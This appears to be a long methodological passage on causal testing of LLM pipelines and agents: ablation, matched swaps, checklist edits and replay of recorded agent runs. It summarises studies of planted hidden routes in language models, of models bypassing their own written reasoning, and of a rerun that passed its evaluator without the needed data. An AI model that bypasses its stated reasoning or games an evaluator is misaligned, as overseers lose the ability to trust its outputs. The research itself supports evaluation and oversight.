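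Deletion and substitution can also agree. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used publicly available classifiers to simulate a second filter. In this filter, 48% of the inputs that reached the arbitrator were malicious, and the arbitrator's benign verdict could release 1,231 benign inputs. Deletion changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on how deletion was defined, and substituting one constant for the other changed 2,009. The arbitrator also made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constants.

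### Constant verdicts as a test

Software engineers check a set of tests by planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş applied this idea to a pipeline stage. They replaced the stage's verdicts with a constant, or with random verdicts that had the same share of positives, and used McNemar's test to check whether the replacement performed differently from the real stage.

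If removing or freezing a stage's verdicts doesn't measurably change the result, the verdicts may hardly affect the output, the stage may be no better than chance, or the benchmark may be too weak to show the difference. The number of benign inputs in Q helps distinguish these explanations. If there are almost none, the verdicts can't usefully affect the result.

They turned this into an automatic check that developers can run after each code change. It needs only two full runs, one of the unmodified pipeline and one with every verdict fixed at "benign". The result for "malicious" follows from blocking every input in R. To test the check, they planted faults in the simulated filter under 42 settings. One fault stopped the release rule from releasing anything. The check detected it in all 42 settings, a test for a fall in overall performance detected it in 20, and a monitor of the classifier's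 accuracy never detected it. When they reversed the classifier's rankings, the monitor detected the fault in 36 settings and the check in 31.

The evidence comes mostly from one filter, and the group's own generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. But the practice they criticise is common. Of the 19 layered filters in their sample of published work, 16 had evaluations that removed or isolated components. None of these evaluations used a constant verdict, and only one fully specified what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage. The group recommends that every such report describe the inputs that reach the stage and how many of them the stage can release, define "off", and give the results for both constant verdicts beside each deletion.

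### Losing information and adding false information

Ablation can put later stages into conditions they never meet in ordinary use. A decider's response to an impossible score may reveal little about how it uses real ones. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, made this problem precise for components inside language models. Replacing a component's value removes information about the input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any input in training. Only the damage from the lost information shows how much the model relied on the component.

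Their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that disturbs the model least. In the notation of a pipeline, Y(x) is the ordinary decision on case x, Y(x, s) is the decision with the score fixed at s, and L measures how far apart two decisions are. The chosen constant is

s* = the value of s that minimises E[L(Y(X, s), Y(X))]

Replacing the signal with a random value, chosen independently of the case, can't do less damage on average than using the constant with the lowest average loss. The random replacement's average loss is a weighted average of the losses from the constants it might pick, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing.

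Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences where it had to choose the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing its output with zeros, 33.0% as much as using averages and 17.7% as much as using random draws. So most of the importance the older methods measured came from spoofing.

Suppose 80% of the scores in pipeline A were high. Fixing every score at 0 would make 69.2% of verdicts differ from the originals, while fixing every score at 1 would make 30.8% differ. Subtracting the 18% baseline leaves 51.2 and 12.8 points, so three-quarters of the excess from fixing scores at 0 comes from giving most claims a false low score. Changing a score from 0 to 1 would still have an effect of 80 points. Optimal ablation measures how much the pipeline needs the information. To find out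 whether the value affects the decision, a replicator still has to compare the two extremes.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it may also activate a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. The intervention then produces the expected answer by the wrong mechanism, which is hard to detect.

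Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four language models. The routes stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which interventions had depended on them. Across about 1.4 million interventions, an edited state's distance from its nearest natural neighbours was almost no help in detecting reliance on a planted route. In a task about the gender of pronouns, the interventions that worked through a planted route tended to lie closer to natural states than the others.

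They had more success checking later parts of the model. Their test forces those parts back into the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well when a planted route pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In a pipeline, a replicator can take a similar precaution by checking the later stages' logs for branches that ordinary cases never use. For example, an ordinary-looking 0 in the score field might trigger a rule for conflicting evidence.

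### Removing evidence by degrees

A replicator can also weaken a signal in steps. Replacing a quarter of pipeline A's scores with random draws lowers the share of verdicts that match the text from 82% to 74%. Replacing half lowers it to 66%, and replacing all of them lowers it to 50%. Pipeline B's share stays at 100%. If a pipeline's verdicts change only at the last step, when the field goes blank, its decider may be reacting to the blank itself.

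Such a series also needs a harmless edit for comparison. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models averaged 74% accuracy on clean prompts, and that accuracy fell steadily as the rate of typing errors rose from 5% to 30%, ending below 40%. Inserting filler left accuracy close to the original level, so editing the prompt doesn't by itself explain the fall.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, degraded the evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages, in four ways and at two levels of severity. With intact English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was right 80.0% of the time. At the 40% level, deleting the most relevant sentences reduced this to 55.8%, while altering key details in them reduced it to 22.1%. Altering them at the 70% level reduced it to 16.8%. False information reduced accuracy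 much more than missing information did, as expected from Li and Janson's distinction. However, Shah counted only "refuted" as correct, so the figures also reflect how readily the model gives that verdict.

The size of the effect depends on what the experimenter measures. Accuracy fell by almost four-fifths between intact evidence and the most severe alteration, but the score another language model gave the explanations fell by less than a fifth, from 19 to 15.5 out of 25.

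Output format can be an even worse measure. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* took 60 cases based on consumer complaints through three stages: a decision, an audit and an escalation step meant to deal with problems. Each case had four versions of the evidence, which made 720 calls to one model. The degraded versions differ in kind, so they don't form a scale of increasing severity.

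| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 42–52% |
| Compressed, with details lost | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% |

An engineer who monitored only the format would have concluded that every kind of damage improved the pipeline. The increase in validly formatted outputs is uncertain where parts of the evidence were missing, because all three intervals for that condition include zero. Formatting also had unusual room to improve, since about half of the outputs from clean evidence had an invalid format.

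Success required a valid format and a positive judgment from the model itself, and no independent person checked those judgments. Because success fell to zero under all three kinds of damage, the measure can't show which kind did the most harm. The results come from a single run, so they don't show how much the figures would vary between runs.

Among outputs with a valid format, the audit stage flagged the damage in all 141 degraded cases, but the escalation stage recovered none of its 112 cases. If the experimenters had used the audit's warnings as their outcome measure, the pipeline would have appeared to handle damaged evidence perfectly.

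## Replacing a signal with one from a matched case

Matched replacement avoids the unusual inputs that ablation can create, because the decider receives a signal that the pipeline produced for another case. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a recipient, the case whose decision is under study. This could be a water-filter claim with weak laboratory reports and a score of 0.
2. Find a donor that is alike in everything relevant except the feature under test, such as another water-filter claim with equally weak reports but a score of 1.
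3. Put the donor's signal in place of the recipient's.
4. Leave the claim, the reports and everything else alone, and run the decider.
5. Compare the decisions with those from control swaps, over many recipients and repeated runs.

### Choosing a donor

If the signal is a single digit, the choice of donor hardly matters, because every 1 is the same character. Matching becomes important when the signal also includes other content, such as a comment on the evidence. The donor should then resemble the recipient in everything else the message conveys, including the kind of product, the number of reports, and the length and format of the comment.

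The donor's reports should also be as strong or as weak as the recipient's. Otherwise, its comment may include praise for evidence that the recipient doesn't have. But a donor whose reports are equally strong and whose score is different is a case that the scorer got wrong, and such cases are scarce. Among 1,000 product claims, 500 have weak reports, and of these, 450 have low scores and 50 have high scores. If all 450 are recipients, each donor's message goes to nine of them on average. The results then depend heavily on those 50 messages, so the analysis should treat recipients that share a donor as a group.

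Matching cases more closely leaves even fewer donors for each recipient. Six yes-or-no features have 64 possible combinations, more than the number of donors. Anyone replicating this work should choose the features in advance and report how many recipients had no match.

Testing whether the strength of the evidence affects acceptance through the score requires a different donor. The replicator gives each weak claim the score that a strong claim received, whatever that score was. The resulting change in acceptance is the natural indirect effect, which is 64 points in pipeline A.

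### Control swaps

A changed decision may be a reaction to the swap itself and not to the new value. Three controls help to detect this:

- **The case's own signal, taken out and put back.** If decisions change more than they do between baseline runs, the process of inserting a signal is affecting them.
- **A signal with the same value from another case.** A change here means that the decider reacts to something else in the donor's message, such as its wording.
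- **An edit of equal size with no relevant content.** For a one-digit score, this could be a change to one digit of the record number.

Among claims with a low score, the expected acceptance rates are:

| What the decider receives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case's own low score, put back | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Another case's low score | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Its own low score and an altered record number | 10% | 10% | 10% |
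| Another case's high score | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Individual verdicts in the controls will still vary as much as they do between baseline runs.

Suppose pipeline B's decider rejects any claim whose score message names a laboratory that doesn't appear in the reports. A replicator takes high-scoring claims, 90% of which pass, and replaces their score messages with low-scoring ones from donors. Each new message names the donor's laboratory, so acceptance falls to zero. Inserting high-scoring messages from donors also reduces acceptance to zero. The effect of the score's value is the difference between these two swaps, which is zero. Comparing only the low-scoring swap with the unmodified pipeline would wrongly attribute a 90-point effect to the score.

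### Swaps in software and neural networks

Software engineers have used a similar exchange to find faults. In *Isolating cause-effect chains from computer programs* (2002), Andreas Zeller exchanged parts of a program's state between a passing run and a failing run. If a value from the failing run makes the passing run fail, that value helps cause the failure. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, an overview of this research, argues that no analysis of the original run, however sophisticated, can replace such testing.

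An operator can search for the field responsible for a verdict by halves. If two score messages differ in eight fields, and swapping all eight reverses the verdict, the operator can swap four of them, then two, then one. These three further tests will find the field, as long as only one is responsible and the verdict doesn't vary by chance.

Researchers call such a swap in a neural network an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits to Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. As *CAuSE* (2025) describes it, the researcher runs the network on one input, records the value of an internal unit, and then runs a second input while holding the unit at that value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only values that actually arise in the model.

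Researchers use these swaps to test a proposed explanation of how a network works. They use the explanation to predict the output after each swap, then measure the share of swaps for which the network produces that output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls this share the interchange intervention accuracy. It can vary greatly with the choice of input pairs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), from Geiger's group, focuses on pairs for which the swap changes the output.

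The three pipelines show why. Suppose the explanation is that the decider accepts exactly when the score is high, and a replicator tests it by swapping scores between random cases. Half of the donors will have the same score as the recipient. The share of verdicts that match the prediction is then:

| Swaps counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor has the same score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Donor has the other score | 90% | 10% | 50% |
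| All swaps | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Swaps between cases with the same score are useful as controls, but they can't test the explanation. Including them raises pipeline B's result from 10% to 50%, although its decider never uses the score.

### Edits with one right answer

In many pipelines, nobody can say exactly what the decision should be after an edit. Somov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing four benchmarks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, so every edit has one correct decision. They edited the structures directly instead of replacing them with structures from matched cases, and they left the original input in the prompt.

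In one example, the model Qwen-3 8B ticked seven of eight items for a student's chemistry answer and gave it a grade of 7. When the researchers removed one tick and asked for the grade again, the model gave a 6, as the rule required.

They used two measures. For case i, let mᵢ be the structure that the model wrote and yᵢ its decision. Let mᵢ* be the edited structure and yᵢ* the decision after the edit. C is the rule that computes a decision from a structure, N is the number of cases, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

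F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

F_ID is the share of decisions that match the model's own structure before the edit, and F_Strong is the share that match both before and after it. For the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC, where the structure is a checklist, the paper reports averages of about 0.72 and 0.49. These match the averages for the eleven smaller models in its results. Including the largest model, Qwen3-235B, lowers them to 0.70 and 0.46. Either way, about a third of the decisions that matched the checklist before the edit no longer matched after it.

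The averages over all twelve models, calculated from the paper's results for each one, are:

| Benchmark | Cases | Structure | Match before edit | Match after edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 1,233 | Grading checklist | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 178 | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 1,252 | Query on a table | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 788 | Step-by-step record of a program | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

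A gap between F_ID and F_Strong doesn't prove that a model didn't use its structure. If the rule is to accept when the score is high, all three pipelines have an F_ID of 0.90. F_Strong is about 0.41 for pipeline C. It is zero for pipeline B, because a decision based on the reports can't match both a score and its opposite. Even pipeline A, whose decider uses only the score, has an F_Strong of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because its random errors can occur in either run.

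Somov's team set the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness but not mistakes in applying the rule. They ask the model for one decision when it writes its own structure and another after the edit. A third request, using the model's own structure unedited, would show how large a gap to expect when the content doesn't change.

Reliance on the structure also depended on the task. Qwen3-235B had an F_ID of 0.83 and an F_Strong of 0.70 on the chemistry checklists, but 0.74 and 0.16 on the programs. The researchers suggest that models that can work out a program's result from its code tend to do that instead of using the edited record.

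Some of the lowest figures may reflect answers that the software couldn't read. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 0.40 to zero under the most forceful instructions. A model choosing between two verdicts is unlikely to be wrong every time, so many of its answers were probably unreadable. A replicator should count such answers separately.

Fine-tuning can improve agreement between the decision and the checklist without making the decision depend more on the checklist. Training Qwen-3 8B to prefer responses that followed an edited structure raised its F_ID on AVeriTeC from 0.72 to 0.93, but its F_Strong went from 0.31 to 0.29. Anyone who monitored only whether decisions matched checklists would have thought the training had worked.

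The researchers also told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that the structure should take priority over the original input, with mixed effects. The strongest version of this instruction raised Qwen-3 32B's F_Strong on AVeriTeC from 0.50 to 0.76 but lowered Qwen-3 8B's from 0.31 to 0.21. A causal claim about a checklist should therefore specify what the prompt tells the decider about that checklist.

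All twelve were open models from families released in 2024 and 2025, and the researchers switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode. The results may not apply to newer models or to systems that reason at length before they decide.

### Corrupting and correcting edits

When a model's structure was correct, Somov and colleagues introduced an error that should change the decision. When the structure was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. Models generally followed the corrupted structures more often than the corrected ones. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

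This matters to an operator who expects staff to repair faulty checklists, because a test that only corrupts good ones could overstate how well repairs will work. But the two kinds of edit used different cases. The corrections were made in cases the model had misjudged, which may be harder, and a correction can change several items at once. A cleaner comparison would test every case with both a correct and a corrupted checklist, regardless of what the model wrote.

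### Handing the calculation to a tool

In a further experiment, eight models each passed their structure to an external program, which computed the decision. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong fell below 0.03. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original gap as 0.63 in this experiment and 0.41 in its main results. Some small models still had trouble copying the checklist into the request. Gemma-2 2B, for example, still had a gap of 0.26 on RiceChem.

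The researchers conclude that the original gap came mostly from the difficulty of applying the rule, although they attribute the failures on CRUXEval to models bypassing the structure. Results with the tool can't separate these explanations, because the tool does the calculation and also stops the input from directly affecting the decision. Withholding the input and letting the model calculate from the structure alone would help separate them. A model that couldn't apply the rule would still fail, while one that had been bypassing the structure would have to use it.

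Greater control didn't make the decisions more accurate. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval. It hardly changed on RiceChem.

### The front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues also appeal to Pearl's front-door criterion (1995), which is meant for researchers who can't intervene. It allows them to estimate the effect of X on Y from records alone, even if something unrecorded influences both. For this, they need a mediator M that carries the whole effect of X. Nothing unrecorded may influence both X and M, or both M and Y. The formula is:

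P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σₘ P(M = m | X = x) Σₓ′ P(Y = 1 | M = m, X = x′) P(X = x′)

The experiment in *Breaking the Chain* doesn't need this criterion, because the researchers set the mediator themselves. It may not satisfy the criterion either, because a direct route from the input to the decision would violate the first condition, and the experiment is designed to test whether models use such a route.

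With the text as X and the score as M, the formula gives the correct effect for pipeline A, 0.64. It gives 0 for pipeline B, where the true effect of the text is 1.00, and 0.32 for pipeline C, where the true effect is 0.82. The formula recovers only the effect that passes through the score and misses the text's direct effect on the decision. This is a problem with the paper's justification, but its edits are still interventions.

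### When the edit contradicts the input

Editing a signal may not change the decision, because the decider can compare the signal with the original material. In one of Somov's examples, a short program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the recorded intermediate value is 4 and the output is 8. The edit changes the 4 to a 7, so a model that follows the record should answer 14. But the code is still in the prompt, so a model that answers 8 may have ignored the record, or it may have used the record, detected the error and corrected it.

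Contradictions can also hide an effect that exists in ordinary operation. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims have clear reports, 200 are borderline, and the decider follows the score only in the borderline cases. Changing the score from 0 to 1 then has an average effect of 20 percentage points across all claims, but a replicator who tests only clear cases will find no effect. The recipients should therefore include cases that could plausibly receive either score.

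### One rationale for every scene

An edit can also have a large effect that is hard to attribute to any one part of the signal. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that receives a camera image, writes a rationale and then gives a command. They replaced every rationale with the same text, which described a right-turn exit sign and a road curving right, and ended with a decision to turn right. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong and missed commands, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

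So the rationale can control the command, but the fixed text changed several things at once. It described objects absent from many scenes, contradicted the images and stated the command itself. A matched donor rationale would have come from a similar scene with a different correct direction.

Lin and colleagues then kept each scene's own rationale and inverted only its direction words, such as "left" and "right". The F1 score fell to 16.80%, so it can collapse even when the rationale doesn't come from a different scene. They argue that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and doesn't just match words. However, the edit also reversed the direction in the final sentence, so a model that only copied the last direction would fail in the same way. In one example, the edited text gives a left-turn sign as the reason for turning right. Changing the reasons but not the final sentence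 would show whether the reasons matter.

Replacing the rationale with meaningless padding of equal length lowered the average log probability of the correct command by 1.81, which is about a sixfold drop in probability if the logarithm is natural. For a second task, planning a path towards a target, the log probability fell by 0.09. This test measured probabilities rather than F1 scores, so it can't serve as a control for the drop in F1 to 11.84%. The paper reports no results for the controls with random or irrelevant rationales mentioned in its introduction. Those results would show how much damage any misplaced text does.

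A better outcome measure would be the share of commands that match the inserted direction in scenes where the model would otherwise have chosen a different one. The F1 score shows that the commands became wrong but not how many became "turn right".

The rationale influenced the model's decision but didn't improve its score. A version trained without rationales scored 73.49%, slightly better than the 72.14% of the version that wrote them.

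### Rejecting bad edits

Researchers can catch some faulty edits before the experiment. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits evidence in cases where a rule combines several conditions into a decision. In most edits, a language model rewrites one piece of evidence, for example by reversing or weakening it. The system rejects the rewrite if it doesn't make the requested kind of change or if it alters any condition other than the target.

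A model then judges the target condition from all the evidence, without access to the expected answer or the kind of edit. The rule, not the model, computes the new decision. Paraphrases and irrelevant insertions are the controls. If the system can't produce a suitable edit, it leaves the result blank instead of recording the decision as unchanged. Replicators should also leave the result blank for recipients without a donor.

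The system kept 6,913 edits, including 1,916 controls. Three people checked a random sample of 400 and found that 97.25% made the intended kind of change. The label for the target condition was right in only 90.75% of the sample, so people still need to review a sample in addition to the automatic checks.

Even a valid edit may leave the decision unchanged. If an application requires both residency and employment, changing the evidence on residency makes no difference when the applicant has no job. In the test set, 256 of the 483 edits that changed the target condition (53%) left the decision unchanged. A replicator who alters one checklist item and sees the same decision should check whether the rule required the decision to change before concluding that the decider ignored the item.

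Such cases are hard to identify just by reading them. Zhang and colleagues used their edits to train a small model to judge whether changing a piece of evidence could reverse the decision. The model was right in 68.28% of 207 test cases, while always answering "no" would have been right in 59%.

### Written and resampled replacements

Researchers who study the written reasoning of language models have often tested it with custom-written edits. In an early example, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues had a model write a mistaken version of one sentence and replaced the original with it. The model under test then continued the reasoning from that point and gave an answer. The researchers took frequent changes of answer as a sign that the model was using its reasoning.

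If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not depend on its reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake in the sentences that followed. A mistake written for the test may also be one the model would rarely make itself.

The alternative is to run the model again and replace the original sentence with the new one it produces. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2025) resamples sentences repeatedly to measure how resilient each one is. Repetition matters because a single new sample may make the same point in different words.

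In the product-claims pipeline, the experimenter can run the scorer on the same weak reports until it produces a message with a high score, then insert that message. It will have the scorer's usual style and refer to the right product and laboratory. But the comment will probably change along with the number, so the experiment tests the whole message. To test the number alone, the experimenter still has to edit it by hand and check that the comment doesn't contradict it.

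Resampling works only if the scorer's output varies between runs. If the scorer gives the same weak reports a high score in one run out of ten, the experimenter needs ten runs on average to get a high score, and 29 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one. If it gives the reports the same low score every time, resampling can't supply a replacement, and the experimenter has to use a donor or write one by hand.

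## Replaying the decision from the same earlier state

Once an experimenter has a replacement score, the decider must run again with everything else unchanged. Rerunning the whole pipeline doesn't guarantee this, because any earlier stage may produce a different output.

Suppose pipeline A's scorer makes new errors on each run. A water-filter claim with strong reports got a low score by chance, and the decider rejected it. The operator rewords the decider's prompt in a way that doesn't affect its decisions, then runs the whole pipeline again. The scorer gives the claim a high score nine times out of ten, so the claim passes 82% of the time, and the rewording appears to have fixed the problem.

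A replay restores the recorded low score and runs only the decider:

| What the operator does | Chance that the claim passes |
|---|---|
| Runs the whole pipeline again | 82% |
| Runs it again with the useless rewording | 82% |
| Replays the decider with the recorded low score | 10% |
| Replays the decider with the score set to 1 | 90% |

The last two rows differ by 80 points, which is the effect of the score on this claim. Comparing the last row with a full rerun would show a difference of only 8 points, because a rerun usually produces a high score anyway.

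In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable full reruns can be. They took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task, and repeated each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed repeat.

Reruns can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the system never obtained the weather records. It didn't obtain them in a full rerun either, but it answered 30% and disclosed that it had relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator accepted this answer, so a count of accepted answers would have included the rerun as a repair.

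### Recording a run and replaying it

Luan's team built a program called SymTrace that records and replays such systems. With small changes, its procedure suits any pipeline whose stages call models or tools:

1. Record the task, the starting state and the settings.
2. During the original run, log every request to a model or tool, along with its settings, its result and its place in the order.
3. To replay, restart the program from the same starting state.
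4. Each time the program makes a request, compare it with the next entry in the log. If the position and content match, return the recorded result without calling the model or tool. If they don't, stop and report the first difference.
5. At the step under test, make the change.
6. Let everything after that run live, and record the decision.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are k decisions with the change, then do the same without the change.

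For the water filter, the program restarts and reads the same two laboratory reports from the log. It then calls the scorer, whose logged output was 0. The operator passes a 1 to the decider instead and runs the decider live.

The program's own code runs again and, given the same results at each step, rebuilds its message lists and counters, so there is no need to save the contents of its memory. This is why the check in step 4 matters. If a request differs from the log, the program is no longer in the recorded state, so SymTrace stops there instead of searching further down the log for a similar entry.

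In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore an earlier state by repeating their agent's recorded actions from the start in a simulated office. Before changing anything, they check that every observation matches the original byte for byte. Repeating the actions also re-creates their effects on the office, but it requires an environment that always responds identically.

### What the log has to contain

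Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists six preconditions for replaying an agent's decision under changed conditions. The log must contain:

1. The exact model, with its version or checkpoint.
2. The full context of the decision, including the input, the definitions of the available tools, and any relevant memory or policy.
3. The random seed or sampling settings, or an acknowledged limit on how much the runs vary.
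4. What any monitor (a model or program that watches the agent) was able to see.
5. The permissions and policy in force at the time.
6. Enough detail about the environment and the tools' side effects to re-create them.

The list includes the fourth and fifth items because an experimenter can't alter a condition that nobody recorded. A pipeline for product claims may have no monitor, but it may well have had a policy in force on the day of the decision, such as a stricter rule for health products.

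Solozobov checked a small set of existing logs against the list, without running any replays, and no log had everything on it. The check covers only whether the information is present, so a replay from a log that passes could still fail to reproduce the decision.

### What breaks a replay

Returning a recorded result doesn't repeat the original request's effects. Suppose the scorer saves its comment in a database and the decider later looks it up. A replay returns the logged message "saved" but writes nothing to the database, so the decider finds an empty entry. According to Luan and colleagues, a replay can avoid this problem in three situations: the restored part contains no saved change that later steps need, the operator can reset the environment and safely repeat the change, or the outside service can restore its own checkpoint.

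The live part of a replay can repeat actions that affect the outside world. If the pipeline emails the manufacturer after each verdict, five replays with the change and five without it will send ten emails. The operator needs to run the replays in a copy of the environment where such actions have no outside consequences.

Outside data can also change between the recording and the replay. In one of Luan's cases, the original run received a normal response from Wikipedia, while the replay received error 429 (too many requests). The replayed system then failed in a different way.

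Hidden state is harder to detect. SymTrace assumes that a program moves to the same next state whenever it receives the same input and results. A program may break this assumption if it reads the clock or an old cache, or if two of its stages race each other. The model can also be hidden state, because Luan's team requested it by a general name and had no confirmation of which version the provider was running.

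### How often a replay reproduces the failure

Luan and colleagues ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. In each failure, human annotators marked the earliest step with an error that someone could have corrected. SymTrace restored the run up to that step and let it continue with no other change. The researchers did this three times per failure and also reran the whole task three times. A language model judged whether each new run had failed in the same way as the original.

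Replay reproduced the failure in 80.78% of runs, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. Replay reproduced 52.43% of the failures all three times, compared with 41.42% for full reruns.

All 6,159 restored steps matched the originals, so they did not cause the remaining variation. In 71% of the failures, there were only two or three steps to restore, so most of the run was live. Replay improved the reproduction rate by about 10 percentage points for those failures, 18 points for failures with four to eight restored steps, and 26 points for failures with nine or more.

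The judge wrongly marked some reproductions as missing. The researchers checked 72 of its decisions and found five clear mistakes, all of this kind.

Even so, about one in five continuations did not reproduce the recorded failure, although nobody had changed anything. A single replay that ends differently is therefore poor evidence that a change worked.

### Repair rates and the missing control

The researchers then tried to repair the same 536 failures. Their own method looked for a suspicious step during the run, restored the run to that point and told the model what seemed to be wrong. They compared it with five alternatives:

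| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Full rerun without advice | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with general criticism | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The random-step and last-step controls used the same replay machinery, so replay alone doesn't explain the 20.15%. Both controls changed the model's instructions by telling it to check the task requirements again and correct any problem at the chosen step, which was never the suspicious one.

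Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice. Running the model again at the suspicious step, without any advice, might also have repaired some of the failures. Measuring this would require a placebo replay, which restores the original input at the same step and lets the run continue.

The reproduction experiment came close to providing one. It replayed runs without advice, but it started from the steps the annotators had chosen and counted repeated failures instead of successes. Since 80.78% of those runs failed in the original way, at most about 19% can have succeeded. That upper limit is too high to help much in interpreting a repair rate of 20.15%. The true success rate is probably much lower, because full reruns seldom succeeded even with three attempts.

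The full reruns may be a weak comparison. They repaired 37 failures, so the other 499 must have used all three attempts, for a total of at least 1,534 attempts. Yet the researchers list only 1,021 API calls for these reruns. A working rerun needs at least one model call, so either the count is incomplete or many attempts ended early.

### The effect as a difference between two replays

A placebo replay is necessary even when the restoration is perfect. Suppose pipeline A's decider rejects a high-scoring claim, as it does one time in ten. The operator restores the same state, adds "please check carefully" to the decider's prompt and reruns it many times. The claim passes 90% of the time, but it also passes 90% of the time in placebo replays, so the added words have no effect and the original rejection was due to chance.

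Canale and Soulis build this comparison into their measure. Let t be the step under test, aₜ the original action there and a′ the replacement. Yⱼ is 1 if the jth continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

effect(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

The first term is the success rate after the change, and the second is the rate after the placebo at the same step. For a score, a′ is the new value, aₜ is the recorded one, and "success" can mean acceptance.

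In ReplayRCA, a small language model (the worker) does back-office tasks for a simulated online shop. It issues refunds, cancels orders and writes to customers. A program checks the final records against the correct result. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and gave them to 13 models, two of which had also served as workers. Each model chose one step and an action to replace it. The original worker then continued alone, five times with the replacement and five times with the placebo. The researchers discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement so that the model couldn't use it to pass instructions to the worker.

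As a placebo, they also replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step. The worker then succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though nothing had been corrected. Compared with a second set of placebo replays at the same steps, the effect was −0.6 points, which is consistent with chance.

| Chosen by | Success after the replay | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | +42.9 points |
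| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | +42.3 points |
| Random step, original action | 27.7% | −0.6 points |

Grok 4.7 had the largest effect of the 13 models, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro's raw success was almost 8 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, but their effects were nearly equal when measured against the placebo, because the worker more often recovered by itself at the steps DeepSeek V4 Pro chose.

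Subtracting 27.7 from every model's raw success would have been wrong because placebo success depends on the step. It would have put Grok 4.7's effect at 28 points, little more than half its measured value. Across the models' choices, placebo success was 19% in the first quarter of a run, 2% in the third quarter, and zero at the final step, because repeating the last action re-creates the recorded result. The models usually chose a step where they thought the worker had made a mistake, and the placebo put that mistake back. A random step may come before the mistake, which gives the worker a chance to avoid it.

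### One failure in detail

In one of the 62 runs, a customer asked for compensation for late deliveries. The worker issued several refunds, sent an email at step 43 and declared the task finished at step 44. The checker rejected the result because the email was missing or incomplete. The models proposed several different repairs:

| Step | Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with placebo | Effect |
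|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A new email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| 43 | A new email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
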